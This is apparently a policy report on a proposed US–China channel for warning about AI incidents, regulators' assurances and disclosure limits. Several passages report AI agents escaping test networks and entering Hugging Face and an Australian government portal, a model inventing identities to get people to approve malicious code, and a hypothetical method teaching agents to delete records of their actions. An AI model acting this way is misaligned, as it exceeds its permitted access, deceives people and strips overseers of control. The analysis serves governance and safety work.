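The first may be the hardest. In winter, 5 p.m. on Friday in Washington is 6 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, so an office that keeps normal hours would miss many warnings. The Treasury negotiated the channel but is not set up to receive emergency messages overnight. The State Department already has a centre that exchanges arms control notifications with Russia around the clock, and it could add a line for China. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry, the police and the internet regulator all have some claim to running the channel.

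Officials who answer the channel will also need technical help, because companies, universities and specialist groups know the most about frontier AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap." A duty officer who receives a warning at any hour must be able to reach an engineer who understands it. OpenAI has asked for more than a line between the two governments. In a September statement quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), it called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities.

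### How a warning gives away capability

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an AI agent under test at an American company found a previously unknown flaw in a common file-transfer program, used it to leave the test network, collected passwords for six hours and entered 40 machines in Shenzhen.

Beijing would learn that the model can find new flaws and carry out a long attack without help, and that one flaw was enough to defeat the isolation of the company's test network. It would also learn that the file-transfer program has a security hole, which Chinese hackers could exploit elsewhere before anyone fixes it.

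A shorter warning that an intruder may have entered a named firm's machines, with a list of addresses to block, would protect the firm nearly as well. Sometimes the victim also needs to know about the flaw, or the next intruder will get in the same way. In those cases, the American company could report the flaw to the software's maker, who would issue a patch to every customer without saying that an AI model had found the problem. But writing and installing a patch can take weeks, and the firm in Shenzhen would be exposed in the meantime.

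The number of warnings could also be used to estimate the number of agent runs. Suppose analysts in Beijing believe that about one agent run in 100,000 ends in a serious escape, and they receive five warnings in a year. Their best guess would be 500,000 runs, but with so few warnings, anything from about 160,000 to 1.2 million would be plausible. More warnings would make the estimate more precise, which is a reason to keep the channel for serious cases.

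Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes starting with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The governments would first share limited information about incidents of concern, including ones already in the news, and add to it over time. Discussing a public case would reveal almost nothing new, but it would give officials practice in using the same words.

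### What should trigger a warning

A trigger can depend on effects, such as harm across a border or an operator's loss of control over a system. It can also depend on capability, such as a model passing an agreed level in a hacking test. Xiao lists five kinds of event for the two governments to communicate about:

- major safety incidents
- unexpected behaviour by frontier models
- significant cyber events that involve AI
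- large failures that affect critical infrastructure
- vulnerabilities in AI systems

Most of these are effects. "Unexpected behaviour" is closer to a capability trigger, because a laboratory could observe it even if it harmed no one, and reporting it would mean describing what the model did.

Three incidents from 2026 are useful test cases. In the first, an OpenAI agent reportedly got into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Xiao's one-sentence, second-hand account gives no times for the escape, its discovery or its containment. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the other two. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. The last two rows of the table are invented.

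| Case | Harm across the US–China border | Loss of control | Model passes a test level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches Hugging Face | Only if it put Chinese users or files at risk | Yes | Possibly |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian portal | No | Yes, unless somebody sent it there | Possibly |
| Anthropic model deceives real people | Only if one of them was in China | Arguable | Possibly |
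| An American payments program fails and freezes a Shanghai bank | Yes | No | No |
| A Chinese model does very well in a hacking test and stays in the laboratory | No | No | Yes |

A strict rule about cross-border harm might therefore not have required a warning to Beijing in any of the three real cases. Hugging Face is based in New York, and Australia is a third country. But Chinese developers, including Z.ai and DeepSeek, publish their models on Hugging Face. If the agent could have changed files there, it could have tampered with Chinese models that people download worldwide. Xiao's account doesn't show whether it could, and investigators might not have known in the first hours either.

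Loss of control is a better trigger for the Hugging Face case. The duty to notify would have started when OpenAI learned that its agent had left the test environment, whether or not anyone had contained it. OpenAI would have had to tell Washington first, under whatever domestic reporting rules applied, and Washington would have decided whether to tell Beijing. If each step had a six-hour limit, any notice would have reached Beijing within 12 hours of the discovery.

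A capability trigger would have required Washington to notify Beijing when the model passed an agreed level of hacking ability. If that had happened before the escape, the notice would have revealed that an American company had such a model, perhaps months before its release, without helping anyone protect Hugging Face. If the model had stayed below that level, Washington would not have had to notify Beijing, although a weaker model can also escape from a badly built test network. Capability triggers would also expose the gap between the two countries, because the leader would reach each level first and the other could measure how long it took to reach the same level.

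The Hugging Face case would have been more dangerous with a Chinese victim. If the agent had reached ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, the company's engineers would have seen an intrusion from American addresses, and officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an attack. Xiao warns that governments under pressure may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate act. At the Brookings event that China Daily describes, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders or might do so.

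The rule should include incidents that could potentially affect the other country. The trigger could read: *an AI system has acted outside the limits its operators set, or has caused damage they did not intend, and it has reached or may reach computers in the other country.* This would cover the frozen bank and the ModelScope case, as well as Hugging Face if Chinese files were at risk. "May reach" would let a cautious government say nothing, but a stricter phrase would apply only after the damage had occurred.

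### A minimal message

The form below contains what a receiving government needs in order to protect its networks. The entries are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time of message | 7, sent at 14:20 UTC |
| Kind of message | Warning (the others are test, update and closed) |
| What is at risk | Servers of a logistics firm in Shenzhen |
| When the activity began | About 02:00 UTC |
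| Is it still going on? | Yes |
| Did the sender's government order it? | No |
| What the receiver can do | Block four listed addresses and reset two listed accounts |
| Next update | 18:20 UTC |

The form leaves out the model, its developer, its method and the cause. The starting time is probably the most revealing entry left, because the receiver can subtract it from the time of sending to learn that the sender took at most 12 hours and 20 minutes to notice the problem. But the firm in Shenzhen needs the starting time to know which of its records to search.

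Answering the question about government orders provides transparency of intentions, the kind Beijing says matters most. A lying government would also answer "No", but the addresses make the answer somewhat more believable, because a government that was really attacking the firm would lose its access by sending them. This works only if the warning arrives early, because an attacker who has already copied everything loses little by sending the addresses.

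A reply could have two stages. A duty officer would confirm receipt within an hour, without needing permission to comment. The receiving government would answer "found", "not found" or "still looking" within a day. Neither reply would mean that the receiving government accepted the sender's explanation.

### Earlier lines, and calls nobody answered

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the channel with the Cold War "red telephone". The US–China record is less encouraging than the American–Soviet one. The 1963 hotline was actually a teleprinter link, and its written messages gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested the line constantly.

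| Date | Occasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | India tested nuclear weapons | Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin talked on their new presidential hotline |
| May 1999 | American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | Jiang did not take Clinton's call for a week |
| April 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The US ambassador could not get senior Chinese officers on the phone in the first hours |
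| January 2021 | Washington feared that Beijing expected an American attack | General Mark Milley phoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to reassure him |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | China cancelled three sets of military talks |
| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary |

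The two governments also opened a direct line between their defence ministries in 2008, but China declined to talk over it in 2023. Its Defence Ministry said afterwards that the Americans had not created a suitable atmosphere for a conversation. Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that when Americans used the hotlines, the phones rang for hours in an empty room.

Chinese leaders answered in 1998, when the crisis was in a third country, and in 2021, when the caller wanted to reassure them. They did not answer when Beijing was angry or had not yet decided what to say. A Chinese officer who picks up the phone before the leadership has settled its position takes a personal risk, and leaders can use silence to show displeasure. Six cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but both are reasons to use written messages with automatic receipts. A short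 daily test message would show each side whether anyone was at the other end, without revealing anything about AI.

The closest precedent for an AI channel is the hotline that Barack Obama and Xi agreed to set up in September 2015 for problems with cybercrime requests. Their agreement called for "timely responses" to requests for help, and neither 2026 text goes that far. But the arrangement lapsed within a few years, and there is little public evidence that the hotline was useful.

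### Do crisis tools encourage risk-taking?

Chinese officials and scholars have long objected to such hotlines, comparing an American offer of crisis communication to a seat belt for a driver who intends to speed. In their view, the US Navy may send more ships and aircraft close to China's coast if it knows that a phone call can settle a collision. Beijing wants fewer patrols, and a working hotline removes one reason for Washington to reduce them.

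The objection is sound in principle, but whether it holds depends on how many more patrols the navy runs because of the hotline. Suppose there are 200 close patrols a year, each has a 1% chance of an accident, and each accident has a 10% chance of becoming a crisis. That gives an average of one crisis every five years. A hotline that cuts the 10% chance to 5% reduces this to one every ten years. If the navy responds by doubling its patrols to 400, the rate returns to one every five years, and the hotline does harm only if patrols rise further.

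For AI, the people who take the risks are mostly engineers at private companies. Competition, cost and their own fear of accidents influence how they test a model, and a channel between two governments probably has little effect on that. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both announced a slowdown in development in September 2026, before the governments had agreed on the channel. An escaped agent also endangers the country it escapes in, as Hugging Face discovered. Close patrols take place near China and not near California, but AI accidents could happen on both sides, because Chinese companies run agents too and would have their own to report.

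The usual Chinese alternative, removing the cause of the crisis, is also harder to defend here. The most direct way to reduce accidents would be to develop AI more slowly and carefully, but in September Beijing, like Trump, rejected the American companies' appeals to do so. Not all Chinese analysts dislike crisis tools. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability more durable, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

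Other evidence supports the objection. Trump agreed to the channel while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails, so the channel may be replacing restraint. It could also make deliberate attacks less risky for the attacker. US government hackers caught inside a Chinese power company could use the channel to claim officially that they had lost control of an AI agent, and Chinese hackers caught in Texas could do the same. Without the channel, they could still invent the excuse, but they would have to explain why nobody had sent a warning.

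The two governments could make it less attractive to excuse an attack as an accident by stating in the agreement that a warning does not reduce the sender's responsibility for the damage. A government that claimed an accident would then owe the victim the same compensation as one that admitted an attack. This might also make honest governments slower to warn, because each message would be close to an admission of liability. A discount for early warnings would restore some of the incentive to warn, for example by halving what the sender owes if the warning arrives before the victim has noticed anything.

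## Disclosure to one's own regulator and disclosure to a foreign state

A government can warn a rival about an AI incident only if its own companies have told it what happened. Chinese developers must tell Beijing a good deal about incidents and about how they build and test their services. U.S. law requires American developers to disclose less, but several let federal testers examine their models closely. Both governments therefore hold information that neither would give the other. A regulator could use that information to assure the other government without sharing the information itself.

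### What Chinese developers submit

Most of what Chinese AI companies disclose to their government goes to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Since March 2022, a company whose algorithms recommend or generate content, and could sway public opinion, has had to file them within ten working days of starting the service. The filing must include a self-assessment that describes the data, the model and how staff can intervene in the results.

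Chatbots and other generative services face a stricter procedure under the Interim Measures of August 2023. Before opening such a service to the public, the developer must assess its security and register it through the CAC's provincial office. Officials can ask to try the service. During a later inspection, they can require the developer to explain where the training data came from, how much there was and how workers labelled it.

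| Procedure | What the company submits | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | The algorithm's type and use, and a self-assessment | The CAC | The provider's name and a short description of how the algorithm works |
| Registration of a generative AI service | A security assessment, labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions | The CAC's provincial office, then its national one | The service, the company, the province, a number and a date |
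| Cybersecurity incident report | The system affected, the time, the damage, the likely cause and the response | The CAC's provincial office, or the police and sector regulator for critical infrastructure | Usually nothing |
| Software flaw report | The product, the version and the flaw | The industry ministry | Only what the ministry or the company announces |

The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Their names are public, but only the government can read the assessments.

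The technical standard TC260-003 sets out what the assessment must contain, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The 5% limit keeps developers from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

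A service could meet the 90% mark while failing every question on a particular risk. Some risks need only 20 questions in the bank, or about ten in a sample of 1,000, so failing all ten would lower the score by one percentage point.

Under incident-reporting rules that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident, and most other companies have four. A full account is due within 30 days of the end of the response. However, the rules seem to be written for victims, so a company whose AI agent breaks into somebody else's network while its own systems keep working normally could argue that it has nothing to report.

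The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It directs the state to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision, and it raises the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, but its AI article gives companies no new filing duty. The CAC has been more active in specific fields. Its December 2025 draft rules for AI companions would require a security assessment once a service has one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

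These requirements leave a large gap because the Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. A company could train a dangerous model and run it in its own laboratory without registering anything. It could probably also publish the weights abroad without registering, since it would not be offering a service in China.

### Why the same file cannot go abroad

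If an American testing office asked Alibaba for the assessment it gave the CAC, several Chinese laws would restrict its disclosure, though none covers every case.

China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. A foreign testing office is neither, so Alibaba's lawyers would look to the law's rules on "important data", which companies can export only after a government security review. Since March 2024, companies have not had to seek this review for data that no authority has designated as important. Test questions may not qualify as important data, but the authorities can designate them at any time.

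State secrets law is harder to predict. It covers scientific and technological secrets that affect national security, and the 2024 revision also provides for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A regulator's comments on a company's model could fall into that category. Because criminal law punishes people who pass state secrets or intelligence to foreigners, an employee who is unsure whether information is covered will probably send nothing.

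China's 2021 rule on software flaws affects AI safety most directly. It requires vendors to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and it bars anyone from sharing details of an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that found a way past a Chinese model's safeguards might therefore be unable to tell American testers, although it could tell an American developer about a flaw in that developer's own product.

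These laws restrict companies and individuals much more than they restrict the state. The CAC could decide for itself to tell Washington that a model had passed. But if Washington asked companies for their files, the companies would have to refuse or risk prosecution.

### What American developers tell Washington

The US federal government has no equivalent of Chinese registration. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It expressly rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for compulsory licensing. The order sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for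 up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The White House said on 3 August that this voluntary scheme was final, but it did not disclose the document, the measurements or a starting date (Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The scheme was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News (2026), *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It covers only cyberattacks, although officials finished it weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies (Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), and those break-ins were as much a failure of control as a demonstration of hacking skill.

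A second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on 5 June and covers AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use. It calls for standard testing methods within 120 days, at "appropriate classification levels". It also orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American interests. A Chinese official who described the CAC's test methods to an American counterpart could reasonably assume that the counterpart's notes would reach those agencies.

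CAISI, the federal testing office, knows the most about individual models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its results show how much damage a model could do if somebody defeated its safeguards. Chinese testers question the finished service with its filters on, so a pass means that the service behaved acceptably.

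The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements did not let the public see the testing and did not include every frontier company. It adds that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to join or if the 30 days are too short. It also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills, so the government's influence over developers goes beyond its voluntary scheme.

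American companies have also made promises to the White House. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for independent audits, internal controls and a board-level committee to review them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar safety commitments through an industry alliance linked to the industry ministry. They promised to keep safety teams and red-team their models before release, but the commitments carry no penalties.

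The firmest American disclosure duties come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in applying the law will matter for AI governance in the United States and abroad. The law fits a bilateral agreement poorly because the reports go to a state office rather than to the federal government, which handles talks with Beijing. The 15-day deadline is also far too slow for the incident channel.

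### What an assurance would say

China's compulsory requirements for AI models mostly concern content, while the United States examines models for dangerous capabilities but does not require them to meet any standard. If each government assured the other that a model "met all applicable requirements," Washington would learn that a Chinese chatbot followed rules on what it may say about the Communist Party, and Beijing would learn almost nothing. Certifying compliance with national rules would be enough if China tested for hacking and the United States licensed models.

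The two governments would have to agree on a short list of dangers first, and each would then apply its own tests to them. An American assurance for Heron, the invented model from the first section, might read as follows:

- The US testing office examined Heron, version 2, between 3 and 28 May.
- It tested for help with biological weapons, with the model's safeguards both on and off.
- Heron met the office's requirement on this danger at the time of release.
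- The office can ask the developer to delay a release, and the developer has agreed in writing to comply.
- This statement does not approve Heron for sale or use in China.

The fourth line describes a power the office does not have now, and Washington would have to negotiate it with each company. Without it, the office could say only that the developer took part in testing. That would still have some value, since NIST says the agreements have led companies to improve their products, but it would not show that anyone would have stopped a bad model.

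The first assurance would include a description of the testing method, which would rarely change. The description would cover who wrote the questions, how long testers had, whether they tested the version that customers use, and who can overrule them. Neither side would give the other the questions, scores or testers' names. Each side would issue assurances only for models that their developers had already announced, so the number of assurances would not reveal how many unreleased models a country had.

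American law and custom would allow this limited disclosure. The executive order promises developers confidentiality and intellectual property protection, and confirmation without scores would reveal little protected information. Classification is more of an obstacle. If the NSA sets its hacking threshold in secret, Washington could not explain to Beijing what a pass meant, and American officials might not want to confirm which models the threshold covered.

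### How aviation regulators do it

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) have relied on parts of each other's work for decades. The two countries concluded an airworthiness agreement in 1991, a broader one in 2005 and detailed procedures in 2017. When Boeing sells a new type of airliner to a Chinese airline, the CAAC starts from the FAA's certificate, reviews the features it considers new or risky, and then issues its own approval, without repeating the whole certification.

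This works partly because the two countries' rules are nearly the same. China modelled its requirements for large aircraft on the American ones. Both, for example, require the manufacturer to show that a full cabin can be evacuated within 90 seconds. The CAAC therefore knows which requirements an aircraft has met when the FAA says that it passed.

The regulators also watched each other work before trusting each other. The FAA observed the CAAC's certification of the ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet, but never certified the jet. It has certified the Y-12, a small Chinese propeller plane, so its recognition of Chinese products depends heavily on the product. Comac's larger C919 airliner entered service in China in 2023 without an American certificate, while Chinese airlines have flown hundreds of Boeings. Recognition has been equal in form but very lopsided in practice. It still survived because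 it brought Boeing customers and gave Chinese airlines aircraft.

Either side can withdraw its trust. On 11 March 2019, the day after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, China's aviation regulator, the CAAC, grounded the type while its US counterpart, the FAA, was still defending it. The FAA grounded it two days later and let it fly again in November 2020, but the CAAC didn't accept the repairs until December 2021. The two crashes killed 346 people, and investigators found that the FAA had left much of the safety work to Boeing's own employees. Outsiders learned from the crashes that a respected regulator's assurance had been wrong.

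AI has few of these advantages. The two countries have no common rulebook, and neither has watched the other test a model. A model that helps someone make a poison leaves no wreckage for foreign investigators to examine. An assurance would not open a market either, so neither government would lose much business if the arrangement collapsed. Disclosure has limits even in aviation. American investigators helped examine the crash of a China Eastern Boeing 737 that killed 132 people in March 2022, but three years later the Chinese authorities had still not published a final report.

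The aviation regulators started small, however, and AI regulators could too. They could begin with one danger, write the requirement jointly in both languages, and attend each other's tests of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Attending the tests would show how the testers work without exposing a secret model.

### Content rules, political control and thin staffing

An American official could object that Chinese testers are trained to find forbidden political speech. The test categories in TC260-003 support this objection, since none of its 31 risks is about malware, biological and chemical weapons, or AI that deceives people or copies itself. The document warns developers about these dangers only in general terms. Washington would also be embarrassed to accept a certificate that rewards censorship.

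Beijing already requires models to pass a test before public release, which Washington does not, and adding questions on pathogens would be a modest change to an existing standard. Those questions would need their own pass mark, because otherwise a model could fail all of them and still score 90% overall. Beijing's assurance to Washington would mention only the shared dangers, so Washington would not have to endorse the rest of the test. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and the American government has since dropped the executive order that supplied many of the quotations. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges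 and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, are less hopeful and see a basic disagreement between the two countries about which values AI rules should serve.

Independence is a problem on both sides. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, and the state that supervises Chinese AI companies wants them to succeed. In the United States, CAISI was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director lost the job within days in April, and the successor resigned a few months later. The centre stopped publishing its safety reports during the summer but released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September. Beijing could understandably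 think that the centre reports on rivals but not on American companies.

A foreign government may care less than a citizen would about whether a regulator can defy its own government. Washington wants to know whether Beijing is telling the truth about a danger that would also harm China, and a regulator close to the leadership can at least make commitments on the leadership's behalf. But that closeness also makes it easy for the leadership to order a false assurance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects even when Americans accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence they can check, and the objection is much stronger when the two sides are rivals.

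Any laboratory could test whether a Chinese open-weight model behaves as the CAC said. The strongest American models are closed, so China would have to take more on trust than the United States would. American negotiators seldom have to defend being the less transparent side. They could offer something in return, such as giving a neutral laboratory access to the American models that carry an assurance.

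Staffing may be the most serious weakness. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Trump said of outside inspection that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Xiao finds that both governments are short of expertise. The CAC's provincial offices check large numbers of chatbots, but presumably few of their staff have tested whether a model can plan an attack.

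This affects how much an assurance is worth. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. If a good regulator stops 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones, about 2.3% of the models it passes are dangerous. If another regulator tests for the wrong things and stops only 10% of the dangerous models, along with the same 5% of harmless ones, about 9.5% of the models it passes are dangerous. The second regulator's assurance is almost worthless, but from the outside it looks the same as the first's.

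Both sides could use a blind trial to find out how good their testers are. A neutral laboratory would take ten open-weight models and alter some of them to give dangerous help when given an unusual prompt. Each regulator would then say which models it would stop. To avoid a ranking, the laboratory would tell the governments only whether both had caught enough. A regulator that failed could hire better people and try again. Camp and Bachman suggest that American national laboratories could supply technical experts for unofficial talks, which would be a good place to rehearse the trial. Regulators could also rely on the independent audits that American companies promised in September, but relying on the companies' own staff would repeat the FAA's mistake.

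### Dangers an assurance could cover

| Danger | What China requires or does | What the United States does | Could an assurance cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | General warning in the standard | Voluntary federal tests | Probably, once both have added a separate requirement |
| Hacking | General warning in the standard | Classified benchmark, voluntary access | Only the fact that testing took place |
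| Theft of a model's weights | General cybersecurity duties | Voluntary partnerships with intelligence agencies | Yes, as a description of procedures |
| Loss of control over an AI agent | Guidance and company commitments | Company commitments | Not yet, because the two have no agreed test |
| Political content | Detailed compulsory tests | No federal requirement | It should leave this out |

The assurance should cover biological weapons first, because both governments fear them, refusals are fairly easy to test, and passing the test reveals little about a model's other capabilities. It should also start with hosted models. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so regulators would have to test what dangerous information those models can produce with the safeguards removed, as well as what they refuse.

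Loss of control is the risk that most worries scientists, and it is also the hardest to cover with an assurance. An agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently in a network its testers did not anticipate, so a regulator that certified it would be promising more than anyone knows how to check. Regulators could still exchange assurances about the safeguards around an agent, for example that its developer logs what it does, that a named person can shut it down, and that domestic law requires the company to report an escape. China would first have to extend its incident rules to the operators of agents that cause harm elsewhere, and the United States would need a federal reporting requirement with a shorter deadline than California's.

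## What is lost when capabilities are not disclosed

Declarations of intent, yearly statements, incident warnings and regulators' assurances all leave out test scores and computing power, which makes them easier for both Beijing and American companies to accept. The omission matters little while the two governments only want to avoid misreading each other, but much more once they want to limit what either of them builds.

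### Five costs of leaving capabilities out

A limit on dangerous models needs an agreed trigger, such as a test score. Suppose the two governments agree that a company must postpone the release of any model that completes more than half of an agreed set of network attacks, and a laboratory in Hangzhou then trains one that completes 60%. If China reports no scores, only Chinese officials know that the clause applies. They may enforce it, but American officials cannot tell whether the laboratory has delayed a dangerous model, is about to release one, or never had one, so they have little reason to hold back an American model in return.

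The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow frontier development. The phrase came from a post by Chinese state television, which wanted Washington to distinguish such threats from ordinary technological competition. Even if the governments agreed on a definition, it would have no effect unless somebody reported when a model met it.

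Rules about procedure are a poor substitute for a limit on research effort. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months in the model, and a common limit on research effort would extend it to 69. Gan concludes that the commitments six American companies signed in September 2026 would not slow such a race, because they provide for audits but do not limit speed. The figures rest on assumed inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they are not forecasts. But the reasoning also applies to a US–China agreement that requires tests without limiting the pace of research.

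Even a clear limit is hard to police without capability data. Suppose both countries promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A violation could look much like ordinary business, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and a company could divide the training among several sites. Without training records, the other government might not learn of the violation until the model appeared, if it ever did.

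Governments have to plan even when they lack information, and planners tend to assume the worst because their superiors forgive them more readily for overestimating a rival than for underestimating one. Suppose China's best unreleased model is six months behind the best American one, but American analysts can only estimate that the gap is between one and nine months. An American company could spend four months on safety tests and keep its lead. If officials plan for a one-month gap, however, they will press the company to finish the tests within a month.

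Bessent reasoned similarly on 8 September, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was guessing about Chinese intentions, but his guess is harder to refute when nobody knows what Chinese laboratories are building. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing has its own worst-case scenario, in which an American laboratory under commercial pressure rushes out a model that nobody can control.

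The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is the best-known case of such planning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40. The American total passed 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the mistake was known and must have had other causes as well. Khrushchev also lied, which probably did more damage than silence would have.

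Secrecy also prevents countries from using each other's discoveries as warnings. Anthropic's early-access project for Claude Mythos began without any Chinese institutions and grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. A Chinese hospital could learn from Anthropic's announcement that Mythos had found new software flaws, but it would have to wait for patches to learn where they were.

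The incident channel would not fill this gap. Suppose a Beijing laboratory notices that a popular training method teaches AI agents to delete the records of their own actions. Nothing has gone wrong outside the laboratory, so nobody sends a warning, and an American company adopts the method a month later. In a real case of this kind, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, and both paused training on new models until they had strengthened their safeguards. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks that honestly showing what American laboratories observe is "a huge way to influence China".

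Finally, the people who defend an agreement at home struggle to show that the other side is complying. If a senator asks how the administration knows that China is keeping its word, an official can produce a Chinese regulator's certificate and little else. Washington is already sceptical. A week after Xi's visit there, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and members of Congress want tougher chip controls. Chinese officials who favour cooperation likewise cannot show their superiors that American laboratories are holding back.

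### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that hawks are hard to satisfy because each side refuses inspections intrusive enough to convince the other side's hawks. Scholars used to treat domestic politics itself as the main obstacle to arms control.

In their account, an agreement must make a state's weapons programme transparent enough that cheating would probably be detected, while still keeping that state secure. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable. If they learn too much, their government will do better by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

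As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a state promises not to train AI models above a certain size, and a rival checks. Both value the agreement at 20 points. The state gains another 30 points if it cheats undetected, but loses its 20 if the rival catches it. If p is the chance of detection, the state expects to gain from cheating when 30 × (1 − p) is more than 20 × p, or whenever p is below 60%. The rival therefore needs at least a 60% chance of catching a violation to deter cheating.

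Satellites and spies alone give the rival a 20% chance of detecting a violation. Inspectors in the data centres would raise that chance, but they would also see how many chips the state owns and which army units rent computing time. Suppose that every extra ten percentage points of detection gives the rival incidental knowledge worth 3 points in a confrontation. Above about 87% detection, this knowledge is worth more than the agreement itself, which is worth 20 points, so any level of inspection that gives a detection chance between 60% and 87% will work.

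Now suppose the data centres hold more military secrets, and each step is worth 8 points. The rival would abandon the agreement once detection passed 45%, but it cannot trust the agreement below 60%. The two states therefore cannot agree on any level, even though both would be better off with a limit. They could agree on a limit if better satellites gave the rival a 60% chance of detection without any inspectors.

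In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some workable level of inspection would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle to workable inspection is the other secrets that inspectors see in the process. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

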